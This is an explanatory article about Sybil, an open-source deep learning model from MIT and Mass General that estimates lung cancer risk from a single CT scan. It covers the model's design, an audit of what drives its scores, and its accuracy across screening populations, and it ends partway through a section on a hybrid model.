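# Sybil, the lung cancer risk model from MIT and Mass General

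## Lung cancer screening and why Sybil was built

Sybil is an open-source deep learning model that estimates a person's risk of lung cancer from a single chest CT scan. Deep learning models learn patterns from many examples instead of following hand-written rules. For each scan, Sybil estimates the chance of a lung cancer diagnosis within one, two, three, four, five and six years. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston (Mass General) and Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan developed and tested it. Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues (2023) introduced it in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, in a paper titled *Sybil*.

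Lung cancer kills more Americans than any other cancer. The American Lung Association's *New Report Highlights Lung Cancer's Toll on California's Residents* (2026) projected more than 229,000 new US cases that year and put five-year survival at 31.0%. Florian Fintelmann, a Mass General radiologist who helped develop Sybil, told MIT News in *MIT researchers develop an AI model that can detect future lung cancer* that about 70% of patients survive five years if diagnosed early, compared with just under 10% if diagnosed late. Only 29.3% of US cases are diagnosed at an early stage, according to the American Lung Association. Screening, which means looking for cancer in people without symptoms, aims to raise that share.

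### Screening with low-dose CT

A CT scanner takes X-ray images from many angles, and a computer assembles them into a stack of slices through the chest. Low-dose CT (LDCT) uses less radiation than an ordinary chest CT, which matters when healthy people have the scan every year.

The case for LDCT rests largely on the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), a randomised trial at 33 US centres. According to *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025), the trial recruited 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked at least 30 pack-years and either still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. A pack-year is one pack of cigarettes a day for a year, so two packs a day for 15 years is 30 pack-years. Participants averaged 56 pack-years. About half had three yearly LDCT scans and the rest had chest X-rays.

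Deaths from lung cancer were 20% lower in the LDCT group (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 26.7%). A later analysis, with longer follow-up and checked causes of death, put the reduction at 16%. Both figures come from the evidence review in *Lung Cancer* (2021) by the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), the expert panel whose advice sets US screening policy. NELSON, a Dutch-Belgian trial of 15,792 people with lighter smoking histories, supports the result. After ten years, it had recorded 181 lung cancer deaths in the screened group and 242 in the control group. The USPSTF notes, however, that screening does not prevent most lung cancer deaths.

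Screening also produces false alarms. A nodule is a small spot in the lung that is usually benign but sometimes an early cancer. The NLST counted any nodule above a set diameter as a positive result, and only 3.3% of its positive results turned out to be cancer. NELSON measured nodules by volume and classed doubtful ones as "indeterminate", and 43.5% of its positive results were cancer. But its reported sensitivity, the share of cancers that the scan detected, was 59%, compared with 93.1% in the NLST.

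US radiologists now manage this trade-off with Lung-RADS, a grading system from the American College of Radiology. The radiologist looks for nodules, judges each by features such as size, density and growth, and gives the scan a category. Categories 1 and 2 count as negative, and the person returns for the next yearly scan. Higher categories lead to an earlier repeat scan or further tests, such as a biopsy. When researchers applied Lung-RADS to the NLST scans after the fact, it produced fewer false positives but missed more cancers than the trial's original criteria.

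Other protocols use a formula to estimate the risk that a nodule is cancerous. In the International Lung Screening Trial, the formula radiologists use combines the nodule's features with information about the patient. According to Gaur and colleagues, patients with a risk of 6% or more have a repeat scan after three months, and those with a lower risk wait one or two years.

The timing of the next scan depends mainly on visible nodules. Mass General's *New AI Tool Predicts Six-Year Lung Cancer Risk From a Single CT* presents this reliance as the gap Sybil should fill, since the model scores a scan whether or not it shows a nodule.

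### Who qualifies, and who gets missed

Since March 2021, the USPSTF has recommended a yearly LDCT scan for adults aged 50 to 80 who have smoked at least 20 pack-years and who either still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. Screening stops once a person has gone 15 years without smoking or becomes too ill to benefit from lung surgery. The previous recommendation, from 2013, started at age 55 and required 30 pack-years.

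Most people who qualify do not get the scan. Published uptake figures range from under 5% to about a quarter, and their dates matter. Ezenwankwo, Yell and Eberth (2026) cite 4.5% for 2015 in *Lung Cancer Screening in the United States, 2024*. Mass General still gave "less than 10 percent" when it announced Sybil in January 2023, in *Artificial Intelligence Tool Developed to Predict Risk of Lung Cancer*. Two different surveys produced national estimates for 2024 of 18.7% of 12.76 million eligible people (HealthDay, *Less than one in five who are eligible undergo lung cancer screening*, 2025) and 24.5% (University of Kentucky, *Markey study finds lung cancer screening rates rising but still low*, 2026). The American Lung Association's November 2026 figure is 24.4%, up from 18.2% in 2022, and Stempniak (2026) gives a range from 13.5% in South Dakota to 38.7% in Massachusetts in *Nearly 25% of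 eligible Americans now screened for lung cancer*. A fair reading is that between a fifth and a quarter of eligible people are screened, and that the share is rising.

Even if everyone eligible were screened, many people who get lung cancer would be left out. Mary Pasquinelli, who directs lung screening at the University of Illinois Chicago, said in CHEST Physician's *AI tools like Sybil poised to improve lung cancer screening, risk prediction* that the current approach misses about half of them. The USPSTF estimates that smoking accounts for about 90% of lung cancers. If both figures are roughly right, most of the Americans missed by the eligibility rule did smoke, but they smoked too little to qualify, quit too long ago, or fell outside the age range.

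Any cut-off misses some cancers, because people with 19 pack-years, or who quit just over 15 years ago, are still at risk. Each person outside the rule has a lower risk than those inside it, but there are far more of them, so together they account for many cancers. The same number of pack-years can also mean different risks for different groups. Black Americans who smoke have a higher risk of lung cancer than White Americans who smoke, and the gap is widest among lighter smokers. In one cohort from the southern United States, the 2013 rule would have covered 56% of the White smokers who developed lung cancer but only 32% of the Black smokers who did. The 2021 change narrowed this disparity. The USPSTF estimated by modelling that it raised the eligible share of Black adults by 107% and of White adults by 78%.

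Pasquinelli said that about 20% of lung cancers worldwide occur in people who have never smoked. Air pollution, other lung diseases and inheritance all contribute to risk. Harvard Medical School's *Rare Inherited Genetic Mutation Is One of Strongest Indicators Yet* (2026) describes an inherited variant of the EGFR gene associated with a 25-fold increase in risk. A screening rule based only on age and smoking cannot identify people who carry this variant.

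One remedy is to ask people about more risk factors. PLCOm2012, a widely used statistical model, combines 11 of them into a six-year risk of lung cancer. The USPSTF considered models of this kind in 2021 but declined to adopt them because it lacked evidence that they would improve outcomes. In its simulations, the models shifted screening towards older people, who have fewer years of life to gain. It also worried that a complicated rule would reduce uptake, which was already low. More recently, *Risk-Based Strategies Superior to USPSTF Criteria for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gotkine and Madeiros, 2026) reported that selection by calculated risk was more efficient than the USPSTF criteria and varied less across racial and ethnic groups. These models still require someone to collect the risk factor information from each person.

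### How Sybil began

Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT, traces the project to a woman named Sylvia, the sister of a close friend. Sylvia was young and athletic and had never smoked. When she developed a cough, neither her doctors nor her family suspected lung cancer at first, and by the time she saw Lecia Sequist, an oncologist at Mass General, the disease was too advanced to reverse. Barzilay told MIT News that after Sylvia's death she and her colleagues kept thinking about how many other patients follow the same course.

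Barzilay leads the AI work at MIT's Jameel Clinic, a centre for machine learning in health. Two MIT doctoral students, Peter Mikhael and Jeremy Wohlwend, are the paper's first two authors. At Mass General, Fintelmann and his team marked the tumours on hundreds of scans for training. The training scans came from the NLST, which enrolled only heavy smokers. Chang Gung, a Taiwanese hospital, was therefore a valuable partner, because it had screened adults regardless of smoking history and could supply scans from people excluded from the NLST.

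The team's main design decision was to give the model only a single LDCT scan, without the patient's age, smoking history or radiologist's notes. Fintelmann explained to CHEST Physician that collecting a patient's family history and exposures takes time, and that this information is often not reliably available in electronic medical records. A model that works from the image alone also does not depend on anyone knowing the risk factors. Sequist made a similar point in Mass General's announcement, describing the scan as a way to look at "collective biology" instead of tallying environmental and genetic risks one at a time.

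Fintelmann also criticized existing AI tools for chest scans as "nodule-centric". They assess a spot that someone has already found and may miss information elsewhere in the lungs. Sybil analyzes the whole scan. Its six-year prediction window comes from PLCOm2012 and similar models.

Smokers are about 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, but Sybil doesn't use smoking history, so it can take account of this only as far as smoking has left traces in the image. Sybil also fits awkwardly with the story of Sylvia, because it needs a scan before it can estimate anything, and under US rules a young woman who had never smoked would not have been offered one. The model is most relevant to what should happen after a first scan. Sybil by itself does not address who should have that scan, but PLCOm2012 does.

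### Ranking people and getting the percentages right

Researchers judge a risk model by whether it ranks people in the right order of risk and whether its percentages are correct. An invented example shows the difference. Ten people have a scan, and doctors follow them all for six years. Two models each estimate every person's six-year risk of lung cancer.

| Person | Model 1 | Model 2 | What happens |
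|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6% | Cancer diagnosis in year five |
| B | 40% | 4% | No cancer |
| C | 30% | 3% | Cancer diagnosis in year one |
| Seven others | 10% each | 1% each | No cancer |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person who gets cancer above a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. In this example, two people (A and C) get cancer and eight do not, which makes 16 pairs. The model scores A above all eight healthy people and C above all of them except B, so it ranks 15 of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.94.

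The C-index, or concordance index, also takes account of when the cancers appear. It adds the pair of A and C, which counts as correct if the person diagnosed earlier had the higher score. C was diagnosed first but had the lower score, so both models get this pair wrong. The C-index is 15 out of 17, or 0.88. The two measures are easy to confuse, and Mass General's press release on Sybil gave the paper's six-year C-indices as AUCs. MIT News quotes a rule of thumb that a C-index above 0.7 is good and one above 0.8 is strong.

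Both models in the table have the same AUC and the same C-index, because Model 2's scores are Model 1's divided by ten, which doesn't change their order. But Model 1's risks add up to 200%, or two expected cancers, which matches the two people who got cancer. Model 2's add up to 20%, or 0.2 expected cancers. In 10,000 people with the same pattern of scores and outcomes, Model 2 would predict 200 cancers where 2,000 occurred.

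Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. It should be checked separately for each risk group. For example, about 2 in 100 of the people given a 2% risk should get cancer. Checking this requires far more than ten people.

Poor calibration does harm when a clinic acts on a risk threshold. Suppose a clinic orders a three-month repeat scan for anyone at 6% or above. With Model 1, all ten people come back early, but with Model 2 only A does, and C, whose cancer is more urgent, waits a year. The problem is common. *Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across populations* (Wong, 2026) summarises a comparison of 16 lung cancer risk models, all of which underestimated the risk in Black participants. Most also underestimated it in White participants.

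### Visible cancers and future cancers

A single risk score can also hide the difference between two abilities. Suppose that C's scan already showed a small tumour and A's showed none. C then had a *visible cancer*, a later-diagnosed cancer that could already be seen on the scan given to the model. A had a *future cancer*, a later-diagnosed cancer that could not be seen on that scan. Finding a visible cancer is detection, which radiologists already do. Anticipating a future cancer is prediction in the ordinary sense, and radiologists have no standard way to do it.

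An overall AUC mixes the two. A third model that only spots existing tumours would give C a high score and everyone else the same low one. C would outrank all eight healthy people, and A would tie with all eight. A tie counts as half, so the AUC would be 12 out of 16, or 0.75. By the usual rule of thumb that is a respectable result, even though the model cannot predict future cancers.

The time between scan and diagnosis roughly indicates whether Sybil is detecting an existing cancer or predicting a future one. A cancer diagnosed within a year of a scan was often already present at the scan, while one diagnosed in year five more often was not. Gaur and colleagues therefore used only Sybil's one-year score when comparing it with models that judge whether a nodule is cancerous now, because that score was the closest match. But timing is an imperfect substitute for re-examining the images, because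 some slow-growing tumours are visible for years before diagnosis. Even re-examination involves judgement, since a faint smudge is easier to call a tumour once the reader knows where the cancer was found.

A model that responds to a visible nodule could still be predicting a future cancer, because the nodule itself may not be cancerous. Guidelines let doctors stop following a solid nodule that has not changed for two years, because it is unlikely to become cancerous. Yet a study covered by AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, found that a lobe of the lung containing such a nodule still had about twice the cancer risk of a lobe without one, up to 12 years after the first screening. One explanation the researchers offered is that the nodule marks tissue more prone to cancer in general.

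In a clinic, a model that detects visible cancers would work as a second reader, and a high score would be a reason to recheck the scan right away. A model that predicts future cancers could be used to schedule later scans. Mass General suggests closer follow-up for patients whose scans are negative under Lung-RADS but whose Sybil scores are high, and fewer repeat scans or biopsies for those with low scores. Cutting back on scans is riskier, because the low score has to remain accurate for years after the scan.

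## How Sybil turns a CT scan into a risk score

A single chest CT examination can produce several stacks of images, which radiologists call series. From the same X-ray measurements, the scanner's computer can build thin or thick slices and apply different reconstruction kernels, which are filters that make the images sharper or smoother. Sybil begins by selecting the series with the thinnest slices, as Simon, Mikhael and colleagues explain in *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* (2023). The developers report in *Sybil* that the model can run in real time in the background on a radiology workstation.

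### From images to features

An NLST scan has 120 to 400 slices of 512 by 512 pixels, according to *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026). That makes 31 million to 105 million brightness values. Sybil's first stage, the encoder, condenses them into a much smaller grid of numbers called features. The encoder is a 3D ResNet-18, a version of a standard 18-layer image-recognition network. Each layer passes small filters over the volume and records how strongly each spot matches a pattern. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers respond to combinations of them. The filters are three-dimensional, so they cover neighbouring slices together. This matters in the lung, where a blood vessel cut crosswise looks like a small round nodule in one slice but continues as a tube through the next.

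The features still form a map of the chest, so Sybil condenses them into two summaries of the whole scan, computed in parallel. Max pooling keeps the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in the scan. Attention pooling takes an average in which each location has its own weight and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a feature has the values 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 at three locations. Max pooling returns 0.9. Attention pooling with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 returns 0.74, while a plain average would be 0.37. Max pooling picks up a strong signal from even a tiny region but discards everything else. Attention pooling can combine several regions, and its weights also form a map of how much each location counts in the average. Sybil joins the two summaries and passes them to the hazard layer, which calculates the risks.

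### Six cumulative risks

The hazard layer starts from a base term and adds an increment for each year. The increments cannot be negative, so the total never falls from one year to the next. Cumulative risk has to work this way because anyone diagnosed within two years of a scan has also been diagnosed within three.

Sobieski and colleagues treat the base term as a logit, or log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. A sigmoid function converts log-odds into a probability between 0 and 1:

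risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

Adding the increments before this conversion keeps every risk below 100%, however large the total. The following example uses an invented scan with a base term of −4.0.

| Year | Increment | Total log-odds | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.3 | −3.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.3 | −3.4 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.2 | −3.2 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 0.2 | −3.0 | 4.7% |
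| 5 | 0.1 | −2.9 | 5.2% |
| 6 | 0.1 | −2.8 | 5.7% |

A higher base term raises all six risks at once, and in practice they move together closely. Sobieski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between Sybil's one-year and six-year risks on 243 scans from a private collection. The six-year score is thus close to a rescaled one-year score, and a visible tumour that raises one will usually raise the other.

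### Averaging and calibration

The developers trained the network five times, and Sybil averages the predictions of the five resulting models. If none of the five predicted risks falls from one year to the next, the average cannot fall either.

The last step is calibration, which adjusts the percentages to match observed cancer rates. Sybil uses isotonic regression, which maps raw scores to observed rates with a step-shaped curve that never goes down. If only 1% of people with a raw score of 4% had developed cancer, the curve would turn 4% into 1%. For a given year, calibration can create ties between patients but doesn't otherwise change their order, so it barely affects the AUC. It could in principle change the order of a patient's six yearly scores if each year had its own curve, but not if all six years shared one.

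Calibrated scores are usually small, because most people who have a screening scan do not get cancer. *Vision-Language Model-Based Semantic-Guided Imaging Biomarker for Lung Nodule Malignancy Prediction* (2025), a study from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), ran Sybil on a screening dataset from Duke University. The middle half of the one-year scores lay between 0.2% and 1%. On the NLST scans that Gaur and colleagues used, the cut-off had to be as low as 0.3% to catch 90% of the cancers, and 90% of the scans without cancer scored below 5.8%. A one-year score of 3% is well above what most people in screening receive, even though it may look reassuring.

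Calibration can also fail in a different population. Li, Salehjahromi and colleagues (2025), in *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, applied Sybil to hospital patients whose nodules had not gone away. Sybil underestimated risk at the low end of the scale and overestimated it at the high end.

### What the developers trained it on

Sybil's training scans date from 2002 to 2007 and come from a trial population that was about 60% male. Published counts of the training data differ, partly because some sources count people and others count scans. The Hospitalist reports 14,185 NLST participants across development, training and testing. Each had up to three yearly scans, so they could have supplied up to about 42,500 scans. Gaur and colleagues list 26,182 training scans, while Sobieski and colleagues count more than 28,000. The higher figure is more reliable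 because Sobieski and colleagues used Sybil's official division of the data. The developers set aside another 6,282 scans for testing.

During training, a loss function turns the model's errors into a single number, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce it. Gaur and colleagues describe three parts:

loss = diagnosis error + affected-lung error + tumour-box error

The diagnosis error is a cross-entropy that compares the prediction for each of the six years with what happened to the patient. It penalises confident mistakes most. If the model predicts a risk of 5.7% and the patient gets cancer, the penalty is −ln(0.057), or about 2.9. If the patient does not get cancer, the penalty is −ln(0.943), or about 0.06.

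The other two parts train the attention weights. One penalises the model when its attention does not match the lung that had the cancer. The other compares the attention with boxes that radiologists drew around tumours. The boxes are necessary only for training, because the model has learned how to set the weights by the time a clinic uses it.

According to *NLST-Sybil* (2025), a public release of these annotations, two thoracic radiologists worked together on the scans of participants who developed cancer within a year of a scan. They drew boxes around each suspicious lesion, slice by slice, using the trial's records of where the cancers were. They also boxed lesions that did not yet look like cancer if a cancer later appeared at the same site. The boxes therefore reflect information that a radiologist first reading a scan would not have, which may help the model learn early signs. They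 cover more than 1,100 nodules on over 900 scans, or only a few percent of all scans.

Sybil processes the whole scan, but two of the three parts of its training loss steer its attention towards tumour locations identified by radiologists or given in trial records. The contrast between Sybil and "nodule-centric" tools is therefore not clear-cut.

### Changes in scanner settings

Sources disagree about how much the choice of series matters. The UCLA study, citing earlier research, describes Sybil's scores as sensitive to slice thickness and kernel. But *Significance of Image Reconstruction Parameters for Future Lung Cancer Risk Prediction* (Simon, Mikhael and colleagues, 2024) found that Sybil's accuracy hardly changed between matched pairs of series from the NLST test set. The one-year AUC was 0.98 with 2 mm slices and 0.99 with 5 mm slices, across 1,288 pairs. It was 0.98 with both the standard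 and the lung kernel, across 1,961 pairs.

The standard and bone kernels also showed no significant difference, with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.86. The confidence intervals were wide (0.70 to 0.99 for the standard kernel), so the test could have missed a sizeable effect. When the team compared combinations of kernel and slice thickness, Sybil did significantly better at years two to four with the lung kernel and 2 mm slices than with the bone kernel and 2.5 mm slices.

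Sybil's scores can shift even if its AUC stays the same, so a hospital that changes its reconstruction settings would also need to recheck its risk thresholds.

Ordinary diagnostic CT scans differ more from the training data because they often use more radiation and an injected contrast dye. In the UCLA study, Sybil had a one-year AUC of 0.66 on 70 patients from a dataset that includes such scans, compared with 0.87 on the Duke screening scans. The researchers attributed the difference to the change in scan type, but results from Li and colleagues suggest that this may not be the whole explanation. Sybil's one-year AUC was 0.67 in their hospital group, which included 167 patients with contrast-enhanced scans, and 0.68 when they kept only the 121 patients without contrast. Everyone in the hospital group had a persistent nodule, so Sybil had to distinguish cancers from benign spots that resembled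 them, which is harder than distinguishing cancers from clear lungs.

### Removing nodules to see what changes

Sobieski and colleagues investigated which parts of a scan produce Sybil's risk score, which accuracy figures do not show. They edited scans and measured how the model's output changed. They presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

The audit covers only the base term, not the increments, which determine how the risk is spread over the six years. The base term's correlation with the yearly risks was 0.90 at year one and higher for the later years, so whatever changes the base term should usually change the risks too.

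The edits had to look realistic because an obvious alteration, such as a grey patch over a nodule, might itself affect the network's output. The team used a diffusion model, which builds realistic images from noise step by step. They trained it on small cubes from about 28,000 NLST scans, hiding part of each cube so that the model learned to fill gaps to match the surrounding tissue. Nodules rarely take up more than 0.1% of the lung, so the model nearly always fills a gap with healthy tissue. To insert a nodule, the team pasted one in from another patient, added some noise and used the model to remove the noise, which blended the nodule into its new position.

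Two radiologists checked the results by trying to tell 20 cubes of real healthy tissue from 20 with a synthetic filling. Their accuracy was 0.57, not statistically different from guessing. They also compared 110 pairs of original and inserted nodules, and the team used these comparisons to choose how much noise to add.

Forty cubes are too few to rule out a modest ability to spot the fakes, and a neural network may respond to traces that radiologists cannot see. It is more reassuring that the score hardly changed when the team replaced random patches of lung away from nodules and areas of high attention. If Sybil were reacting to the editing itself, these edits should have changed the score too.

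### Do nodule effects add up?

For a scan with several nodules, the team produced every possible combination of nodules kept and removed, and ran Sybil on each. Three nodules give eight versions of the scan. They then described the results with a simple formula:

base term ≈ background + effect of each nodule + interaction of each pair

Suppose an invented scan has nodules A and B. With both removed, the base term is −4.0. With only A it is −3.0, and with only B it is −3.8. A adds 1.0 and B adds 0.2, so the base term with both would be −2.8 if their effects were independent. If Sybil gives −2.7, the remaining 0.1 is their interaction. With more nodules, the method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a nodule's effect over the different combinations of other nodules present.

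Adding up the separate effects of each nodule reproduced Sybil's output almost perfectly for most scans, and including the effects of pairs of nodules removed nearly all the exceptions. The remaining failures mostly involved unusually large nodules, which the diffusion model replaced poorly. Sobieski and colleagues conclude that Sybil processes nodules largely independently.

Some of this fit is guaranteed, however. With one nodule, the formula has two numbers to fit to two versions of the scan, so it always matches exactly. With two nodules, the formula with interactions has four numbers to fit to four versions, so it also matches exactly. LUNA25, one of the two datasets, averages only about 1.5 annotated nodules per scan. Scans with more nodules are the informative ones, and a separate result for them would make the claim stronger.

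### Nodules and background

The same method gives the share of the risk that comes from nodules. In the invented scan, the base term corresponds to a risk of 6.3% with both nodules and 1.8% without them, so the nodules account for 71% of the 6.3% risk.

In LUNA25, many confirmed cancers had a share close to zero, which means that removing the annotated nodules hardly changed Sybil's score. Nodules had a larger effect in the private collection of 243 scans, which had more severe cases. The LUNA25 result may understate how much tumours affect the score. That dataset gives only the centre of each nodule, so the team had to remove a sphere around it, which could leave part of an irregular tumour behind.

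The background that remains can contain information about risk, such as emphysema, a form of lung damage common in smokers, as well as other information about the patient. Gaur and colleagues note that the original paper showed Sybil could accurately classify a person's sex, height, weight and smoking status from the scan, but this does not establish that its risk score depends on all of them. Sobieski and colleagues found tentative evidence that the background score tended to be higher in older patients (p = 0.05 in one dataset and 0.027 in the other). They suggest that bone density indicates age, but they did not test this.

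Individual scans show how a score can be reasonable or go wrong. In one patient without cancer, five nodules supplied 60% of the predicted risk. Nearly all of that came from a large, dense nodule that a radiologist would also have found suspicious. In another false alarm, one nodule contributed the most at first, but on later yearly scans the score depended on a different one. A third patient had cancer and a high score, but the malignant nodules contributed almost nothing to it overall.

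Sobieski and colleagues replaced regions of scans where Sybil's attention was high and found that features outside the lungs affected its predictions. These included what looked like metal snaps on a hospital gown, a metal object behind a patient's back and an enlarged thyroid. In one patient without cancer, two ECG electrodes on the chest accounted for half of the predicted risk. The researchers suspect that Sybil has learned to associate electrodes with serious illness, and they argue that such shortcuts make deployment unacceptable.

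These cases show that the failure can happen, but not how often, because the team chose them as illustrations. The size of the risk matters too, since an error equal to half of a 1% risk is much less likely to change a patient's care than one equal to half of a 20% risk. A hospital could measure both by comparing scores before and after digitally removing electrodes from a large, unselected set of scans.

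### Inserting nodules across the lung

Inserting nodules into scans let the team test location separately from the nodule itself. They placed each of 20 nodules in 12 patients' scans, making 240 patient–nodule pairs, and tried about 900 positions for each pair. They recorded the change in the base term for each of the roughly 200,000 insertions.

The same nodules raised the score more in the upper lobes than in the middle or lower lobes, and this pattern did not vary detectably between patients. An upper-lobe position also raises the estimated risk in established clinical models. Whether the nodules were in the left or right lung made no difference, as doctors would expect.

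Sybil was less sensitive to nodules near the lung's outer edge. Distance from the edge alone explained only 7% of the variation in inserted nodules' effect on the risk score, but 46% once the analysis allowed each nodule its own baseline effect and trend with distance. Malignant nodules lost more of their effect near the edge than benign ones did. This is worrying because adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, usually arises in the outer lung. In the real scans, Sybil also missed a malignant nodule near the edge year after year. Still, the 200,000 insertions used only 12 scans and 20 nodules, so the size of the drop in sensitivity in other patients is uncertain.

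Sobieski and colleagues propose that zero-padding causes the weakness. Convolutional networks commonly add a border of zeros around their input so that filters can operate at the edges, and this can weaken the signal there. Sobieski and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the padding and retraining the model. The chest wall lies between the edge of the lung and the edge of the image, so the effect of the padding would have to reach some way inward. Another possible cause is that a nodule beside the dense chest wall stands out less than one surrounded by air-filled lung.

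## How accurate Sybil is in screened populations

The developers tested Sybil on three sets of scans not used for training. One came from held-out NLST participants. The other two, from Mass General and Chang Gung, provided external validation, meaning tests on patients from places that supplied none of the training data. The one-year AUCs and C-indices below come from *Sybil*, and the six-year AUCs come from Mass General.

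| Cohort | Scans | 1-year AUC (95% CI) | 6-year AUC | Six-year C-index (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLST held-out set | 6,282 | 0.92 (0.88 to 0.95) | 0.75 | 0.75 (0.72 to 0.78) |
| Mass General | 8,821 | 0.86 (0.82 to 0.90) | Too little follow-up | 0.81 (0.77 to 0.85) |
| Chang Gung | 12,280 | 0.94 (0.91 to 1.00) | 0.74 | 0.80 (0.75 to 0.86) |

The Mass General scans came from routine screening between 2015 and 2021, under the 2013 US eligibility rule. The scans from Chang Gung, in Taiwan, date from 2007 to 2019, and any adult there without a history of cancer could take part. The Hospitalist gives the cancer prevalence as 3.4% at Mass General and 0.9% at Chang Gung. If those are shares of scans, cancer followed about 300 scans at Mass General and 110 at Chang Gung. An AUC's precision depends mainly on the number of cancers, so Chang Gung's confidence intervals are no narrower than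 Mass General's even though it had more scans.

Sybil has its lowest one-year AUC but its highest C-index at Mass General, probably because follow-up there was short. Simon and colleagues later studied the same Mass General cohort together with scans from Brigham and Women's Hospital, and found that 31% of the combined scans had only one year of complete follow-up and 2% had all six years. When follow-up is short, most of the cancers counted in the C-index are those diagnosed soon after the scan, which are easier to rank, so the C-indices are a poor basis for comparing hospitals.

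Simon and colleagues also had to exclude 27.6% of their initial study population for lack of follow-up. They counted people as cancer-free only if the cancer registry held no diagnosis and at least one later screening scan was negative. A person whose nodule looked suspicious on every later scan, but who never received a diagnosis, would fit neither the cancer group nor the cancer-free group. Such people are among the hardest to classify, so their absence may have raised the AUC.

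Sybil's one-year AUC also differed between the two Boston hospitals. It was 0.97 at the Brigham and 0.86 at Mass General, a statistically significant gap, although both screened under the same rules. By subtraction, only about 40 of the 341 scans that preceded a cancer came from the Brigham, and the gap was no longer significant from the second year onwards. Still, the one-year gap is as large as any between the three original cohorts, so a published AUC may not hold for a hospital's own patients.

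The developers also compared Sybil with Lung-RADS 1.0 on first-round NLST scans. Among people without cancer, Sybil gave false positives in 8% of cases, compared with 14% for Lung-RADS, according to The Hospitalist. Raising the cut-off on any risk score can reduce false positives, so the lower rate is an advantage only if Sybil still catches as many cancers.

### Why accuracy falls with each year ahead

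At Mass General, Sybil's AUC fell from 0.86 at one year to 0.82 at two, 0.79 at three and four, and 0.78 at five. It fell more steeply in the NLST test set, from 0.92 at one year to 0.86 at two and 0.75 at six.

Sybil is less accurate over longer periods mainly because the later years add more future cancers, which are harder to rank than those already visible on the scan. AuntMinnie's *Open-source DL model does well for identifying lung cancer risk* gives a one-year AUC of 0.94 for visible cancers and a six-year AUC of 0.70 for future cancers among heavy smokers in a Korean study. Risk also changes after the scan as some people quit smoking and others continue, which the scan can't reflect.

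The published figures understate the drop because they are cumulative. The six-year AUC covers every cancer that appears within six years, including the easy ones from the first year. Suppose that a third of the cancers appear in the first year and that Sybil ranks these with an AUC of 0.92. An overall AUC of 0.75 then implies about 0.67 for the remaining cancers:

(1/3 × 0.92) + (2/3 × 0.67) ≈ 0.75

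If half of the cancers appear in the first year, the figure for later cancers drops to 0.58, not far above guessing. These shares are invented, but the figure for later cancers is certain to be lower than the overall figure whenever early cancers are easier to rank.

### Tests in a mostly Black population

After the 2023 paper appeared, Barzilay told MedTech Dive that the team still had to show how Sybil performs in African American and Hispanic patients, who were underrepresented in the validation data. Gaur and colleagues note that only five of the scans with a lung cancer diagnosis in the NLST test set came from Black participants.

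Mary Pasquinelli and her colleagues at the University of Illinois Chicago tested Sybil on 2,092 baseline scans from their hospital's screening programme, taken from 2014 to 2024. Behrman (2025), in *Sybil AI Model Demonstrates Strong Performance in Predicting Lung Cancer Risk*, reported the results from that year's World Conference on Lung Cancer. The patients were 62% non-Hispanic Black, 16% non-Hispanic White, 13% Hispanic and 4% Asian, and 68 of them developed lung cancer. Sybil's AUC was 0.94 at one year, 0.90 at two, 0.86 at three, 0.85 at four, 0.80 at five and 0.79 at six.

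Pasquinelli's team found that the results stayed strong among Black patients alone, and also when it excluded cancers diagnosed within three months of the scan. The second analysis is a useful check because most of those cancers were probably already visible on the scan. Behrman gives no figures for either analysis. The work was not independent of Sybil's developers, because it belongs to the Sybil Implementation Consortium, which, according to the University of Illinois Cancer Center's *Promising AI Tool for Lung Cancer* (2025), includes Mass General's parent organisation and MIT.

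Sixty-eight cancers are enough to show that Sybil can rank risk well in a mostly Black population, but too few to show that it works equally well for each group. If each group's share of the cancers matched its share of the cohort, about 42 were in Black patients and 11 in White patients. For an AUC of 0.79, a standard formula gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08 with 42 cancers and ±0.16 with 11. Sybil's AUC could be 0.1 lower for Black patients than for White patients, and a study of this size would probably not detect the difference. The real margins are wider because many patients had less than six years of follow-up. AUC also does not measure calibration, and Behrman gives no calibration results for any group.

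Other researchers at the same health system have obtained weaker results. Zakkar, Krule and colleagues, in *Improving lung cancer health equity by applying deep learning* (2024), ran Sybil on 1,450 scans and found a one-year AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.94 on NLST scans. They found no sign that Sybil missed more cancers in African American patients than in White patients. One-year sensitivity was 0.84 for African American patients and 0.80 for White patients, and specificity was 0.78 and 0.77. But their figures imply that roughly one in seven scans of African American patients and one in four scans of White patients were followed by cancer. In Pasquinelli's cohort about 3% of patients developed cancer, so Zakkar and Krule's group was not a typical screening population.

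A larger study raises more concern. In *A hybrid computer vision model to predict lung cancer in diverse populations* (2026), Salahudeen, Zakkar and colleagues combined Sybil's score from the scan with seven clinical features. According to the manuscript, they ran Sybil with its default settings, then entered its score and the clinical features into a support vector machine, a standard classification method. The ranges below cover the six yearly predictions.

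| Test group | AUC, clinical features alone | AUC, clinical features and Sybil |
|---|---|---|
| NLST | 0.64 to 0.67 | 0.78 to 0.91 |
| Illinois, all patients | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.68 to 0.80 |
| Illinois, Black patients | – | 0.63 to 0.72 |
| Illinois, after retraining | – | 0.70 to 0.87 |

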